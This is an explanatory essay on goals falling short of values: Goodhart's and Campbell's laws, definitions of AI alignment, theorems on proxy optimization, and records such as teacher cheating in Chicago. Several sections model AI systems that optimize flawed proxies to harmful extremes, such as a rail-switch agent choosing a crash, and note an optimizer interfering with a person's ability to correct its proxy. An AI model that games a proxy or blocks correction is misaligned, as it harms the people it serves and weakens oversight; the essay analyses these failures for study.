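# When goals fall short of the values behind them, and whether AI widens the gap

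## What it means for a goal to fall short of a value

Organisations and computer systems usually work towards measurable goals. A school raises test scores, a company raises revenue, and the software that orders a social media feed raises the number of clicks. People set these goals because they care about something much harder to measure, such as learning or friendship. The two often improve together, but sometimes a system reaches its goal without improving what people care about, or while making it worse. Management scholars and economists described this problem in human institutions decades ago. AI researchers study their own version, the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue.

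Kerr (1995) uses universities as an example in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, a revision of his 1975 management paper. Society hopes that professors will teach well, but universities reward them almost entirely for research and publications. Few professors win teaching prizes, which bring little money, and universities rarely punish bad teaching. Publications also help professors get jobs at other universities, while good teaching is hard to document. Kerr concludes that professors act rationally when they concentrate on research, even when this harms their students. Students likewise pursue grades because employers and graduate schools look at them, and some buy term papers or plagiarise.

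The example supplies the vocabulary for the rest of the subject.

| Term | Meaning | In Kerr's university |
|---|---|---|
| Intended value | What the people who set up or rely on a system want from it | Professors who do good research and teach well |
| Proxy | A measurable stand-in for an intended value | A professor's publications |
| Goal | What the system in fact works towards | Publishing more |
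| The gap | The difference between how well a system does on its goal and how well it serves the intended value | Long publication lists, neglected students |
| Optimization pressure | How hard and how widely a system searches for ways to raise its proxy | How much of a career depends on publishing |

A proxy can be recorded for years without causing harm. It becomes a goal when someone ties pay or promotion to it, or programs a system to optimize it.

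Kerr showed that professors have reason to put research ahead of teaching, but he did not show that students learn less as a result. *Why do Institutions of Higher Education Reward Research While Selling Education?*, a review of economic theories of higher education, includes a theory that researchers teach higher-order skills better than other teachers do. If that theory is right, a university that rewards research also gets good teaching, and the gap is smaller than it looks. Settling the question would require measuring what students learn from each kind of professor, which Kerr did not do.

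### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. For example, pupils with higher test scores may tend to know more, and this pattern may hold well while nobody acts on the scores. If a ministry then pays schools by the score, schools have a reason to raise scores in any way they can, including ways that teach nothing, and a high score is no longer strong evidence of what a pupil knows.

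The shorter, popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, *Goodhart’s Law*, traces these words to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She was also writing about universities, in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), which examined the spread of audits through British higher education.

Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, dates from the same decade as Goodhart's. The more heavily decision-makers rely on a social statistic, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell's point about distortion adds to Goodhart's law. When a school drills its pupils in the answers to one test, the scores become useless to officials and the pupils also get a worse education.

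Both laws describe tendencies, and neither gives a threshold at which a measure fails. The amount of optimization pressure matters. A teacher who glances at test results to see who needs help puts very little pressure on them, while a search that tries millions of options and keeps whichever scores best puts a great deal on its measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the failure as overuse: people rely on a metric that can improve a system until further optimization becomes "ineffective or harmful". It is ineffective when the proxy keeps rising but the intended value stays the same, and harmful when the value falls.

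### Where the gap comes from

Sometimes the value is hard to measure. Kerr argued that many reward systems are bad because managers are fascinated by "objective" criteria and because some parts of a job are much easier to see than others. A baseball player's home runs are easy to count, but a player who gives up his own chance of a hit to advance a teammate gets less credit in the statistics and a smaller raise.

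In other cases the goal-setter wrote the goal carelessly. Kerr described an insurance company that gave "outstanding" employees a yearly raise of 5 percent, nearly everyone else 4 percent, and the grossly negligent 3 percent. An employee who was absent or late three times within six months lost the entire raise. Most employees therefore stood to lose four or five percentage points for poor attendance but could gain only about one for better work. Even so, the rule did little to improve attendance, because an absence of several days counted only once. A worker close to the limit did better to stay at home until an earlier absence had dropped out of the six-month count. Nobody at the company wanted this, and a better rule could have prevented it.

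The third source is a difference of interests. Kerr called his version hypocrisy, because the people who hand out the rewards may be getting the behaviour they want, whatever they claim in public. He pointed to American jurisdictions where judges promise voters to be tough on crime, but defence attorneys supply much of the money for the judges' election campaigns and the law bars prosecutors from contributing. Measuring toughness more precisely would not change who funds the campaigns.

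It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a goal falls short of a value because of carelessness or because people's interests differ. In Broward County, Florida, a psychiatrist who examined an elderly or disabled person for the court earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence. Of 598 proceedings begun and completed there in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. The fee schedule may have been a mistake or may have served someone's interests. The figures don't show how many of the verdicts were wrong, since families and officials may bring mostly clear cases to court.

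### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) starts from the difference of interests and divides the alignment problem by whose goals count. It uses "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls an AI system. Direct alignment means the system pursues goals consistent with its operator's. Social alignment means it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

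Even direct alignment is difficult, because the operator has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and rely on the system to turn it into the right actions. In Korinek and Balwit's example of a failure to convey a goal, Tim tells his phone at 11 p.m. to "call Jon", meaning his brother Jonathan, but the phone calls and wakes his boss instead. In their example of a failure in implementation, Ted leaves race out of the data for a program that screens job applicants because he wants it to be free of bias. The program picks up names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its decisions are still biased.

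In two further examples, Mark builds a recommendation system that maximizes engagement, meaning observable activity such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent, and the system increases political polarization. In the first, Mark learns of this and changes nothing. Korinek and Balwit count that as a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved the goal he gave it while harming society. In the second, Mark is dismayed, and they count it as a failure of direct alignment, because he had left something he cared about out of the goal. The software and its effects on the public could be identical in both cases, so an outsider would need evidence about Mark as well as the software to tell which failure had occurred.

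A system can have direct alignment without social alignment because of what economists call externalities, effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated. An operator has little reason to consider these effects unless he is altruistic or a law or social norm makes him. Social alignment, as Korinek and Balwit use the term, requires a system to weigh benefits and harms as society would. It does not require eliminating all externalities. Most societies accept, for example, that a firm hurts a rival by winning its customers.

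However, society may have no settled view. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method, except letting one person dictate, turns individual rankings of options into a complete and consistent ranking for the group. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ranking, in which people may agree that option A is better than both B and C but disagree about how B compares with C. On their definition, a system violates social alignment only if it makes choices that society generally agrees it would not make. This standard is hard for a critic of Mark's product to meet, because most people would prefer less polarization, other things being equal, but tend to disagree about how much enjoyment or free speech they would give up for it.

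### From connection to revenue

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) follows a single value up through the layers of a social media business. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation system has only engagement metrics, which can look much the same for an hour of replying to an old friend and an hour of arguing with strangers that the user later regrets. The company summarises engagement as daily active users, the number of people who use the service on a given day, which leaves out what they did there. In the market, that figure becomes quarterly revenue. In a variant of the chain, "ad impressions", the number of times users see an advertisement, come between the user count and the revenue.

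Everyone in this chain can do their job well. The engineer raises engagement, the manager raises the user count, and the investor picks a company whose revenue is growing. Edelman and colleagues describe such systems as locally aligned with the operator's intention but misaligned with the interests of broader society. They argue that AI systems and the institutions around them must be aligned at the same time. An engineer who found a good measure of connection would still have to defend it to managers who report daily users to shareholders.

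One objection is that revenue carries some information about value, since people can leave a service that gives them nothing. Edelman and colleagues answer arguments of this type by disputing the assumption that people choose what benefits them, because choices mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and a record of choices cannot separate these. They propose "thick models of value", which keep some of the reasons behind a choice. How much of the original value survives each step of the chain is an empirical question, and the chain includes no figures for it. Edelman and colleagues present the chain as an illustration and add that real institutions do not form such a strict hierarchy.

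### Whose values?

"Society" and "users" are both groups of people who want different things. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures misalignment within a particular group on a particular issue, since two agents can agree on one issue and conflict on another. An agent may be a person, an organisation or an AI system. The score is the probability that two agents picked at random from the group have conflicting goals. If 100 agents split evenly between two goals that exclude each other, the score is about 0.51. If 90 hold one goal and 10 the other, it is about 0.18.

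Kierans and colleagues give a worked example with a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. For each pair they set a conflict value between 0 and 1, multiply it by a factor for how much the issue matters to the two agents, and average the results over the three pairs. For groceries every conflict value is 0.1, because the customer wants convenience and low prices and the other two profit from providing them, and the score is 0.09. For household goods the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, while the recommendation system's goal is the largest possible bill. They set that conflict at 0.9, and the score is 0.42. The average over both areas is 0.26.

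These inputs are assumptions, and changing them changes the result. If the conflict between the customer and the recommendation system were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the household score would be 0.32. The model also doesn't account for power, so a retailer that sets prices for millions of people is as likely to be selected as any one of its customers.

This model measures conflict between agents' goals, not the gap between a goal and the value behind it. Two agents with the same goal have a conflict of zero, so a town where parents, teachers and officials all want higher test scores counts as perfectly aligned on schooling, even if the pupils are learning less. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address whether an agent's actions turn out well for the agent itself. Their method is useful for locating disagreement, and it requires anyone who calls an agent "misaligned" to specify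 with whom and about what.

### The dispute over the word "misaligned"

Researchers disagree about whether to call Mark's system misaligned in the version where he gets what he wants. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three competing uses of the term "AI alignment". Under Task Reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Under Social Judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Takeover Avoidance concerns future systems smarter than humans, and under it a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the world. A recommendation system that maximizes clicks as its designers wished, but makes its users addicted or polarized, can be aligned under Task Reliability and misaligned under Social Judiciousness.

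There is a good case for using "alignment" narrowly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, and Korinek and Balwit observe that an operator may want something that harms others. By Christiano's definition, Mark's engineers have nothing to fix. The remedy lies with legislators, regulators and public pressure, and using one word for both problems may lead people to the wrong remedy. A second reason is that, according to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on AI takeover.

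Those who prefer the broad use start from the harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Kierans and colleagues cite with approval, holds that the AI in social media is already misaligned with humanity. Edelman and colleagues object that even perfect alignment with the organization operating a system can lead to bad outcomes, so under a definition that covers only the operator, a system could count as aligned while leaving many people worse off.

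Jha and colleagues do not choose among the three uses and argue that no single concept could cover them all, because a measure that serves one can set back another. A language model that makes fewer false statements spreads less misinformation, which is a gain for Social Judiciousness. It is also more competent, and people who worry about takeover may see that as a drawback unless specific safeguards come with it. One objection is that the three aims rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues concede that some work, such as filtering a model's training data, serves several of them. But they answer that auditors still have to decide whether to look for demographic bias or for an ability to self-replicate, and that the phrase "alignment with human intent" in the EU's AI Act does not help them choose. This shows that conflicts can occur. Jha and colleagues do not try to count how often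 they do, because they think the concepts have to be clear first.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one specifies who the system is aligned or misaligned with. Both camps could accept that Mark's system is aligned with its operator and misaligned with its users.

### The two claims

People who worry about AI and goals often make two claims together, though either could be true without the other. The existence claim is that systems in use today already reach goals that fall short of the intended values. The amplification claim is that more capable AI would make the gap larger or more harmful.

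Showing that the gap exists requires evidence that a system did well on its proxy and a separate measure of the intended value, because success on the proxy cannot show whether the value was served. For a school, the separate measure could be a second test that nobody taught to. For a feed, it could be what users report, although what people say they want is also an imperfect guide. Learning or friendship may decline for unrelated reasons, so the evidence also has to include a comparison, either with similar people whom the system did not affect or with the same system under another goal. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that the gap exists. Showing that it is common takes much more than a collection of striking examples like Kerr's, which he picked for their folly.

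The most direct test of the claim that AI widens the gap would give systems of increasing capability the same goal and track the intended value separately for each. It should also distinguish a larger gap from a more harmful one. Korinek and Balwit expect alignment to matter more as people delegate to AI more often, in situations with higher stakes and with less oversight. All three changes could multiply the harm even if the gap in each decision stayed the same. They argue separately that the gap itself would grow, because the more capable a system is of optimizing a single goal, the greater the danger that it does so to the detriment of the operator's other goals.

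Greater capability could also shrink the gap. Korinek and Balwit wrote in May 2022 that AI systems would probably not use common sense to resolve ambiguities, as a human assistant would with Tim's late call. Language models have since become much better at this kind of inference, which should narrow the part of the gap that comes from carelessly worded goals. Better inference alone does not help when a company wants engagement and says so clearly. A fair test of the amplification claim would therefore report results separately for values that are hard to measure, badly written goals and conflicts of interest. No such test is possible for systems more capable than today's, so the case for amplification in those systems has to rest on extrapolation from weaker ones.

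## Mathematical models of what happens when a proxy is optimized

A mathematical model can represent an optimizer much stronger than any that exists. Whoever builds the model must also state the conditions under which increasing a proxy lowers the value behind it.

The simplest case needs only two numbers. In an invented example, a teacher splits ten hours a week between material that will be in the test (a) and material that will not (b). Pupils need both, so the true value of the teaching is √(ab), but the proxy measures only a.

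| Hours on a (the proxy) | Hours on b | True value, √(ab) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Between two hours and five, both the proxy and the true value rise. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls to zero, slowly at first. An official who sees only *a* sees steady progress throughout the table. Researchers have since measured similar rise-and-fall curves in experiments with language models.

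### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a general version of this case. It describes the state of the world by L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility, which is the true value in the model, goes up whenever any attribute goes up. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, so only states within the budget are feasible. Each attribute also has a lower limit.

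The person cannot write down everything she cares about, so she gives a robot (the paper's term for any AI agent) a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The proxy is the robot's only connection to what she wants, and the robot changes the world step by step to push it towards the highest level the budget allows.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses a similar intuition in his scenario of easily measured goals crowding out the rest.

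An attribute at its floor is not always a disaster, so harm requires further conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two:

- Going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or bad. Formally, for any level of utility, the set of states that fit the budget and reach that level is compact, which means closed and bounded.
- At least one uncounted attribute has a low enough floor.

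When both conditions hold, optimizing the proxy eventually takes true utility below any given level, provided the floor is low enough for that level. This happens whichever attributes the person put in the proxy and whatever algorithm the robot uses. Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the first condition. If each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses, a trade that was worthwhile at the start eventually loses more value than it adds.

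Their example is a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are finite, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure. As the proxy is optimized, true value rises at first, levels off and then drops. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of attributes.

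If no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, optimizing it gives this feed about 7.1 of each and none of the other two attributes, for a total of about 14.1. The best possible feed has 5 of all four attributes, for a total of 20. Optimizing the proxy therefore worsens a feed that began at 18 but improves one that began at 12.

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the second theorem shows only that optimization would do harm if some floor were low enough, and the actual floor may be higher. In his example, someone cares about happiness (x) and beauty (y), true value is x + y, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. Maximizing happiness alone yields about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss in true value for someone who started with 3 of each, but a small gain for someone who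 started with 2 of each.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any true value with a lower limit. Every state within the resource budget reaches any level set below that limit, and because the condition ignores the floors, the set of such states is unbounded and therefore not compact. But a proxy can fail even when true value has a lower limit. In the example of the teacher's hours, true value never falls below zero, so the second theorem does not cover the case, but the value still collapses.

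Neth therefore looks for a better condition, starting from the idea that in the best feasible states, not all uncounted features are at their minimum. The teacher's best week includes five hours on b, while fully optimizing the proxy leaves none, so it cannot produce the best week. This weaker condition is more plausible for a school or a feed, but it also supports a weaker conclusion. It shows only that full optimization misses the best outcome, not that it leaves things worse than at the start.

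### Limiting the impact or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up can prevent the harm. One is to stop the robot from affecting anything the proxy leaves out. If the uncounted attributes stay unchanged, and the proxy values the counted ones as the person does, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. Suppose the teacher spends two hours on a and four on b and has four hours free. With b held at four, a can rise to six, and true value rises from 2.8 to 4.9. If she has already allocated all ten hours, a cannot rise, so the rule prevents improvement as well as harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a robot leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

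The other change is to let the person update the proxy as the work goes on. This works only with a further assumption, because a destructive robot might wipe out much of an uncounted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one, and the only safe response would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an uncounted attribute only when it needs the resources for a counted one.

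The person then counts whatever would currently add the most value per extra unit of resources. With two hours on a and eight on b, another hour on a is worth about 1 and another hour on b about 0.25, so a is a good proxy. At five hours each, the two are equal and she should stop. At eight hours on a, she should be counting b. As long as she switches in time, true value never falls.

The two remedies also work together. If the person always counts the attribute she cares about most and the one she cares about least, and the robot leaves the others unchanged, the process converges to the best possible state.

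These proofs hold only under demanding conditions. The robot must not change the world faster than the person can react, and it must not interfere with her ability to change the proxy. She must also know which attribute matters most at each point, even if it is one she left out because it was hard to measure. This requires less of her than writing down all her values, but a ministry that cannot measure curiosity may also fail to notice when curiosity has become scarce.

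### Proxies that count everything, but crudely

The model covers only proxies that ignore some attributes, which Neth calls subset proxies. He points out that a proxy can be crude even if it depends on every attribute. If true value is a weighted sum αx + βy and nobody knows the weights, the obvious proxy is x + y. This proxy includes both attributes, so the first theorem does not apply.

A crude proxy of this kind can do very well. If true value under Neth's budget is 2x + y, so that happiness counts double, maximizing x + y gives a true value of about 9.97, while the best possible is about 10.21. Getting the weights wrong by a factor of two therefore reduces true value by about 2 percent.

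In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) respond to Neth's point by arguing that counting every attribute does not guarantee safety. They study "tradeoff proxies", which increase with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rate. They prove that, when the feasible set is bounded, optimizing some tradeoff proxy will reduce true value to a given level or below if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier has a true value that low. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing.

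In their example, a restaurant's AI agent buys the ingredients and prepares the meals. It values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. With a fixed budget, it can make a few good meals or many poor ones. The frontier includes a point where it serves the most meals and satisfies nobody, so some proxy that rises with both measures has its maximum there.

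This can easily happen with the teacher's hours. Suppose the proxy is 2a + b, which rewards every hour of either kind. The proxy is 12 when a is two hours and 20 when a is ten, so a strong optimizer again drops b entirely, and the true value is zero. The weights are off by a factor of two, as they were in Neth's budget. The outcome is much worse because an hour taken from b always adds one hour to a, whereas each further unit of x in Neth's example uses more of the budget than the last.

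Cross and colleagues show that a proxy can be sensitive to every attribute and still be harmful. As they acknowledge, their theorem concerns whether a harmful proxy exists, not how likely anyone is to end up with one, so it does not show that crude proxies usually fail. A tradeoff proxy also gives some protection, because the optimizer ends on the frontier and does not waste resources. It can end at the very worst feasible state only if the feasible set has an unusual shape.

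The same qualification applies to their other results, which concern a proxy that is right almost everywhere. In one, an AI agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which makes the trains crash. The agent's values match on the first three, but it gives the crash 1.0. A test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the states would pass this agent, which would then choose the crash if it were a strong optimizer. Cross and colleagues prove that in worlds with a continuous range of states, no such test is strict enough unless it requires perfect agreement. One can always construct a faulty proxy by adding a spike to the true values at the worst state, narrow enough that the test will almost never sample it.

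Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a spike is an artificial construction. Estimating how probable a harmful proxy is would require knowing which proxies a training process tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest that training may favour simple ones, but the probabilities then depend on how one defines simplicity.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of a more natural mistake. The proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at an "instrumental goal", a state that is useful only for reaching something else, where the proxy gives a modest reward of its own. The policy with the highest average proxy reward goes to the instrumental goal and stays there. Someone who saves money for a purpose and ends up only saving has made the same mistake. The theorem covers a single constructed environment and doesn't show whether the same thing happens in real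 ones, a question the paper also raises.

### Proxies with an error

The models so far specify what the proxy leaves out or gets wrong. A statistical approach instead treats the proxy as the true goal plus an error from an unspecified source. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses this approach to study what happens when someone selects very hard on the proxy. The result depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often the goal and the error take extreme values. Hard selection stays useful if extreme errors are rare compared with extreme values of the goal, but it can become useless or do harm if the error has the heavier tail.

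Suppose a program picks the highest-scoring answer from a set of candidates whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. If each score is off by at most one point, the highest-scoring of 100,000 candidates will have a true quality close to 10. Searching more candidates improves the answer, and the scoring error hardly matters.

Now suppose the score is exact except for one answer in a thousand, where a scoring flaw adds anything up to a million points. With ten candidates, the flaw almost never appears, and the winner's quality averages about 9. With 100,000 candidates and the same scoring rule, about 100 trigger the flaw, and the one with the largest bonus wins. Its quality averages about 5, no better than an answer picked at random.

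If answers that trigger the flaw also tend to be bad, the result is worse than a random pick. This is likely when someone has to give up quality to exploit the flaw, as a school does when it drops untested subjects to make time for drilling. Checking the scores on ordinary answers would reveal almost nothing, because 999 out of 1,000 scores are exactly right. A high correlation between a proxy and a goal in everyday data is therefore weak evidence about how good the answers will be under hard selection.

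Drawing on this work, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that harm is plausibly the default result of strongly optimizing general-purpose AI, because the proxy's error is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. Since nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful, they call for a limit on how far developers optimize such systems.

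The second step is better supported than the first. Without data on the tails, one cannot tell a harmless error from a dangerous one. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that most errors are dangerous. Maier and colleagues do not measure the tails of any real proxy. Such measurements would be hard to make, because ordinary samples almost never contain the errors that matter.

### How much a designer would have to specify

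If proxies fail because they omit things or contain errors, designers could try to supply more information about what they want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information would be enough. They consider "consequentialist" objectives, which reward an agent for outcomes regardless of how it achieved them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The alternative is to evaluate actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people.

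In their model, the agent knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy that scores best on the proxy. They define catastrophe using two baselines. An agent that knows nothing is useless but harmless, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network that falls over. An agent that knows everything about the world and pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold set between these two baselines, so random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence.

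Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information that a safe proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences:

bits of information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. It is averaged over the environments the agent might face, and the outcome is the one with the highest average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, between the safety threshold and the score from pursuing an arbitrary goal. It grows as that score approaches zero. In practice, the designer has to identify a long list of safe outcomes, because any one of them will probably be unattainable.

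If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal scores one millionth, and p is one in a billion, then D is about 9 bits and the designer must supply at least 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte. That would be feasible, but Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

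The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so that learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a second. Real preferences have far more structure. Marklund and colleagues recognize this and extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes. They argue that the requirement stays just as large, but this relies on the further assumption that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group were as broad as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt", a capable agent could almost always reach some member of it, so p would be close to 1 and the minimum would shrink to D alone. The main open question about this result is therefore how far people's values can be summarized in broad groups.

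Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalize the agent for moving away from the harmless behaviour of an agent that knows nothing, and they vary the strength of the penalty. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some amount of optimization pressure will give a better result than the starting point. The theorem requires only that some of the uninformed policies could turn out better than others. In the teacher's table, too, raising a from two hours to five increases the true value even though the proxy ignores b.

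The theorem does not show how to find the right amount of pressure, and the guaranteed improvement may be very small. It also concerns a suitably chosen proxy, so it does not guarantee that a penalty will work for the proxy a company uses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that this kind of penalty does not solve the problem when the errors have heavy tails.

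Developers already apply such limits when they keep a language model close to its earlier version while training it on human feedback, or when they stop training early. Cross and colleagues favour the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of taking the single best. If a harmful spike covers a millionth of the options and a quantilizer picks from the top hundredth, it lands on the spike about once in 10,000 choices, whereas a perfect maximizer would do so every time. All of these methods give up some of the benefit of a capable system, so a company under competitive pressure has a reason to loosen them.

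### What the models assume

Most of these results describe a single optimizer that pursues a fixed proxy as far as it can. Few institutions behave like that. Teachers have professional standards and limited energy, and a ministry can revise its tests every few years. As Neth points out, long-run results don't show how quickly the harm arrives. A school that stops at five hours on *a* has benefited from its proxy, and the theorems don't imply that it must go further. The models fit better where competition keeps up the pressure to optimize or where software automatically searches a huge number of options.

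It is also uncertain how well an AI system fits the description. Maier and colleagues point out that a trained model never fully satisfies its training objective, because its capacity, data and training time are finite. It may therefore pursue something other than the proxy, which adds a further error. Companies also often freeze a model's parameters before deploying it, so it no longer optimizes a reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open when frozen systems are safe. Until someone answers that question, their theorem is more informative about future agents that actively plan for an outcome than about a typical model in use today.

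These models also keep the environment and the person's values fixed. But a recommendation system changes what its users watch, and its later training data reflect those changes. Maier and colleagues call this feedback performativity and leave it out of their argument because the research is too preliminary. If a feed also changes what people want, it is no longer clear which values should be used to judge the result. The models use a single scale of true value, although pupils, parents and employers may want different things from the same school.

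The amplification claim depends on what "more capable" means. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the budget is fixed and a more powerful robot gets closer to the proxy's maximum. More capable AI might also enlarge the budget. If the teacher had twenty hours, dividing them evenly would double the true value from 5 to 10, but maximizing a would still use all the hours and leave the true value at zero. Extra resources therefore help only if something keeps the optimizer from spending them all on the proxy.

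In real institutions that something is often a rule or another person. The models include it only as a minimum for each attribute, and the level of that minimum greatly affects the outcome. If a law guaranteed three hours a week for untested material, the same optimizer would stop at seven hours on a and three on b. The true value would be about 4.6, below the best possible 5 but above the teacher's starting value of 4.

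## Records of schools, hospitals and welfare agencies run by proxies

Public institutions have worked towards numerical goals for decades. Their records cover things that the mathematical models leave out, such as inspections, dishonest staff and appeals to tribunals. Four cases have unusually detailed records. People made all the decisions in two of them, while software ranked people or calculated what they owed in the others.

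| Case | Intended value | Proxy | Who or what applied the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago schools, 1993–2000 | Pupils who can read and do mathematics | Scores on a yearly multiple-choice test | Teachers and school officials |
| English health service, early 2000s | Prompt and good care | Share of patients seen within a time limit | Hospital and ambulance managers |
| US care programs, 2013–2015 | Extra help for the patients who need it most | Predicted medical costs | An algorithm, with doctors reviewing some cases |
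| Australian benefits, 2015–2019 | Recovery of money that people really owed | Mismatch between averaged yearly income and reported income | An automated calculation |

All four cases are well known because something went wrong and someone investigated it. Like Kerr's examples, they therefore cannot show how often proxies fail, but can show how a gap arose and how someone detected it.

### Test scores in Chicago

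Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills mainly to show teachers and parents how a child was doing. A new chief executive then attached penalties to the results. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. If the school did not improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a year.

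In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt estimated how many teachers or administrators had cheated, for example by changing pupils' answers. They had every answer that pupils in grades three to seven had given since 1993, but they could not examine the answer sheets for erasures, so they looked for two statistical signs of cheating.

One sign was a jump in scores followed by a fall. Most of what a pupil learns lasts into the next year, but answers that a teacher filled in do not help on the next test. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's average gain against all others in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated:

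fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

If a class ranks at 0.95 one year and its pupils rank at 0.10 the next, it scores about 1.7 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.5 for a class in the middle both years.

The other sign was an odd pattern of answers. The quickest way for a teacher to cheat is to fill in the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets, so Jacob and Levitt searched for blocks of identical answers that were unlikely to occur by chance, given the pupils' ability. They also checked whether answers across the whole class were unusually similar, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

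Suspicious answers and a large jump and fall in scores can each have an innocent cause. The two were almost unrelated in most classrooms, but the share with a large jump and fall rose steeply among classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how many of these classrooms would have shown both signs if the weak relationship in the middle of the distribution had continued, and counted the excess as cheating. Depending on the cutoffs, they found serious cheating in 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classrooms each year, which they summarised as 4 to 5 percent.

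The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed many altered classes. When the researchers tested it by correcting six answers on the answer sheets of half a class, it missed more than 40 percent of the classes they had altered. It wrongly flagged only about 2 percent of simulated classes in which a good teacher had produced the same improvement honestly.

The best evidence came from spring 2002, when the district let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The classrooms they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous spring, twice the district average of 14.3. On the retest their gain was only 12.6. Classrooms with large gains but ordinary answer patterns had gained 20.6 points, and on the retest their gain was 21.1. Because the retest separately measured what pupils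 knew and included a comparison group, it is strong evidence of a gap between scores and knowledge.

In a classroom one standard deviation below average, each of the two 1996 policies that raised the stakes increased the chance of cheating on a given test by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, from a base of 1.1 percent. Cheating did not increase in classrooms with average or better pupils. The increase in weaker classrooms fits Campbell's law, and it happened even though the district did not reconstitute any elementary school on probation during those years.

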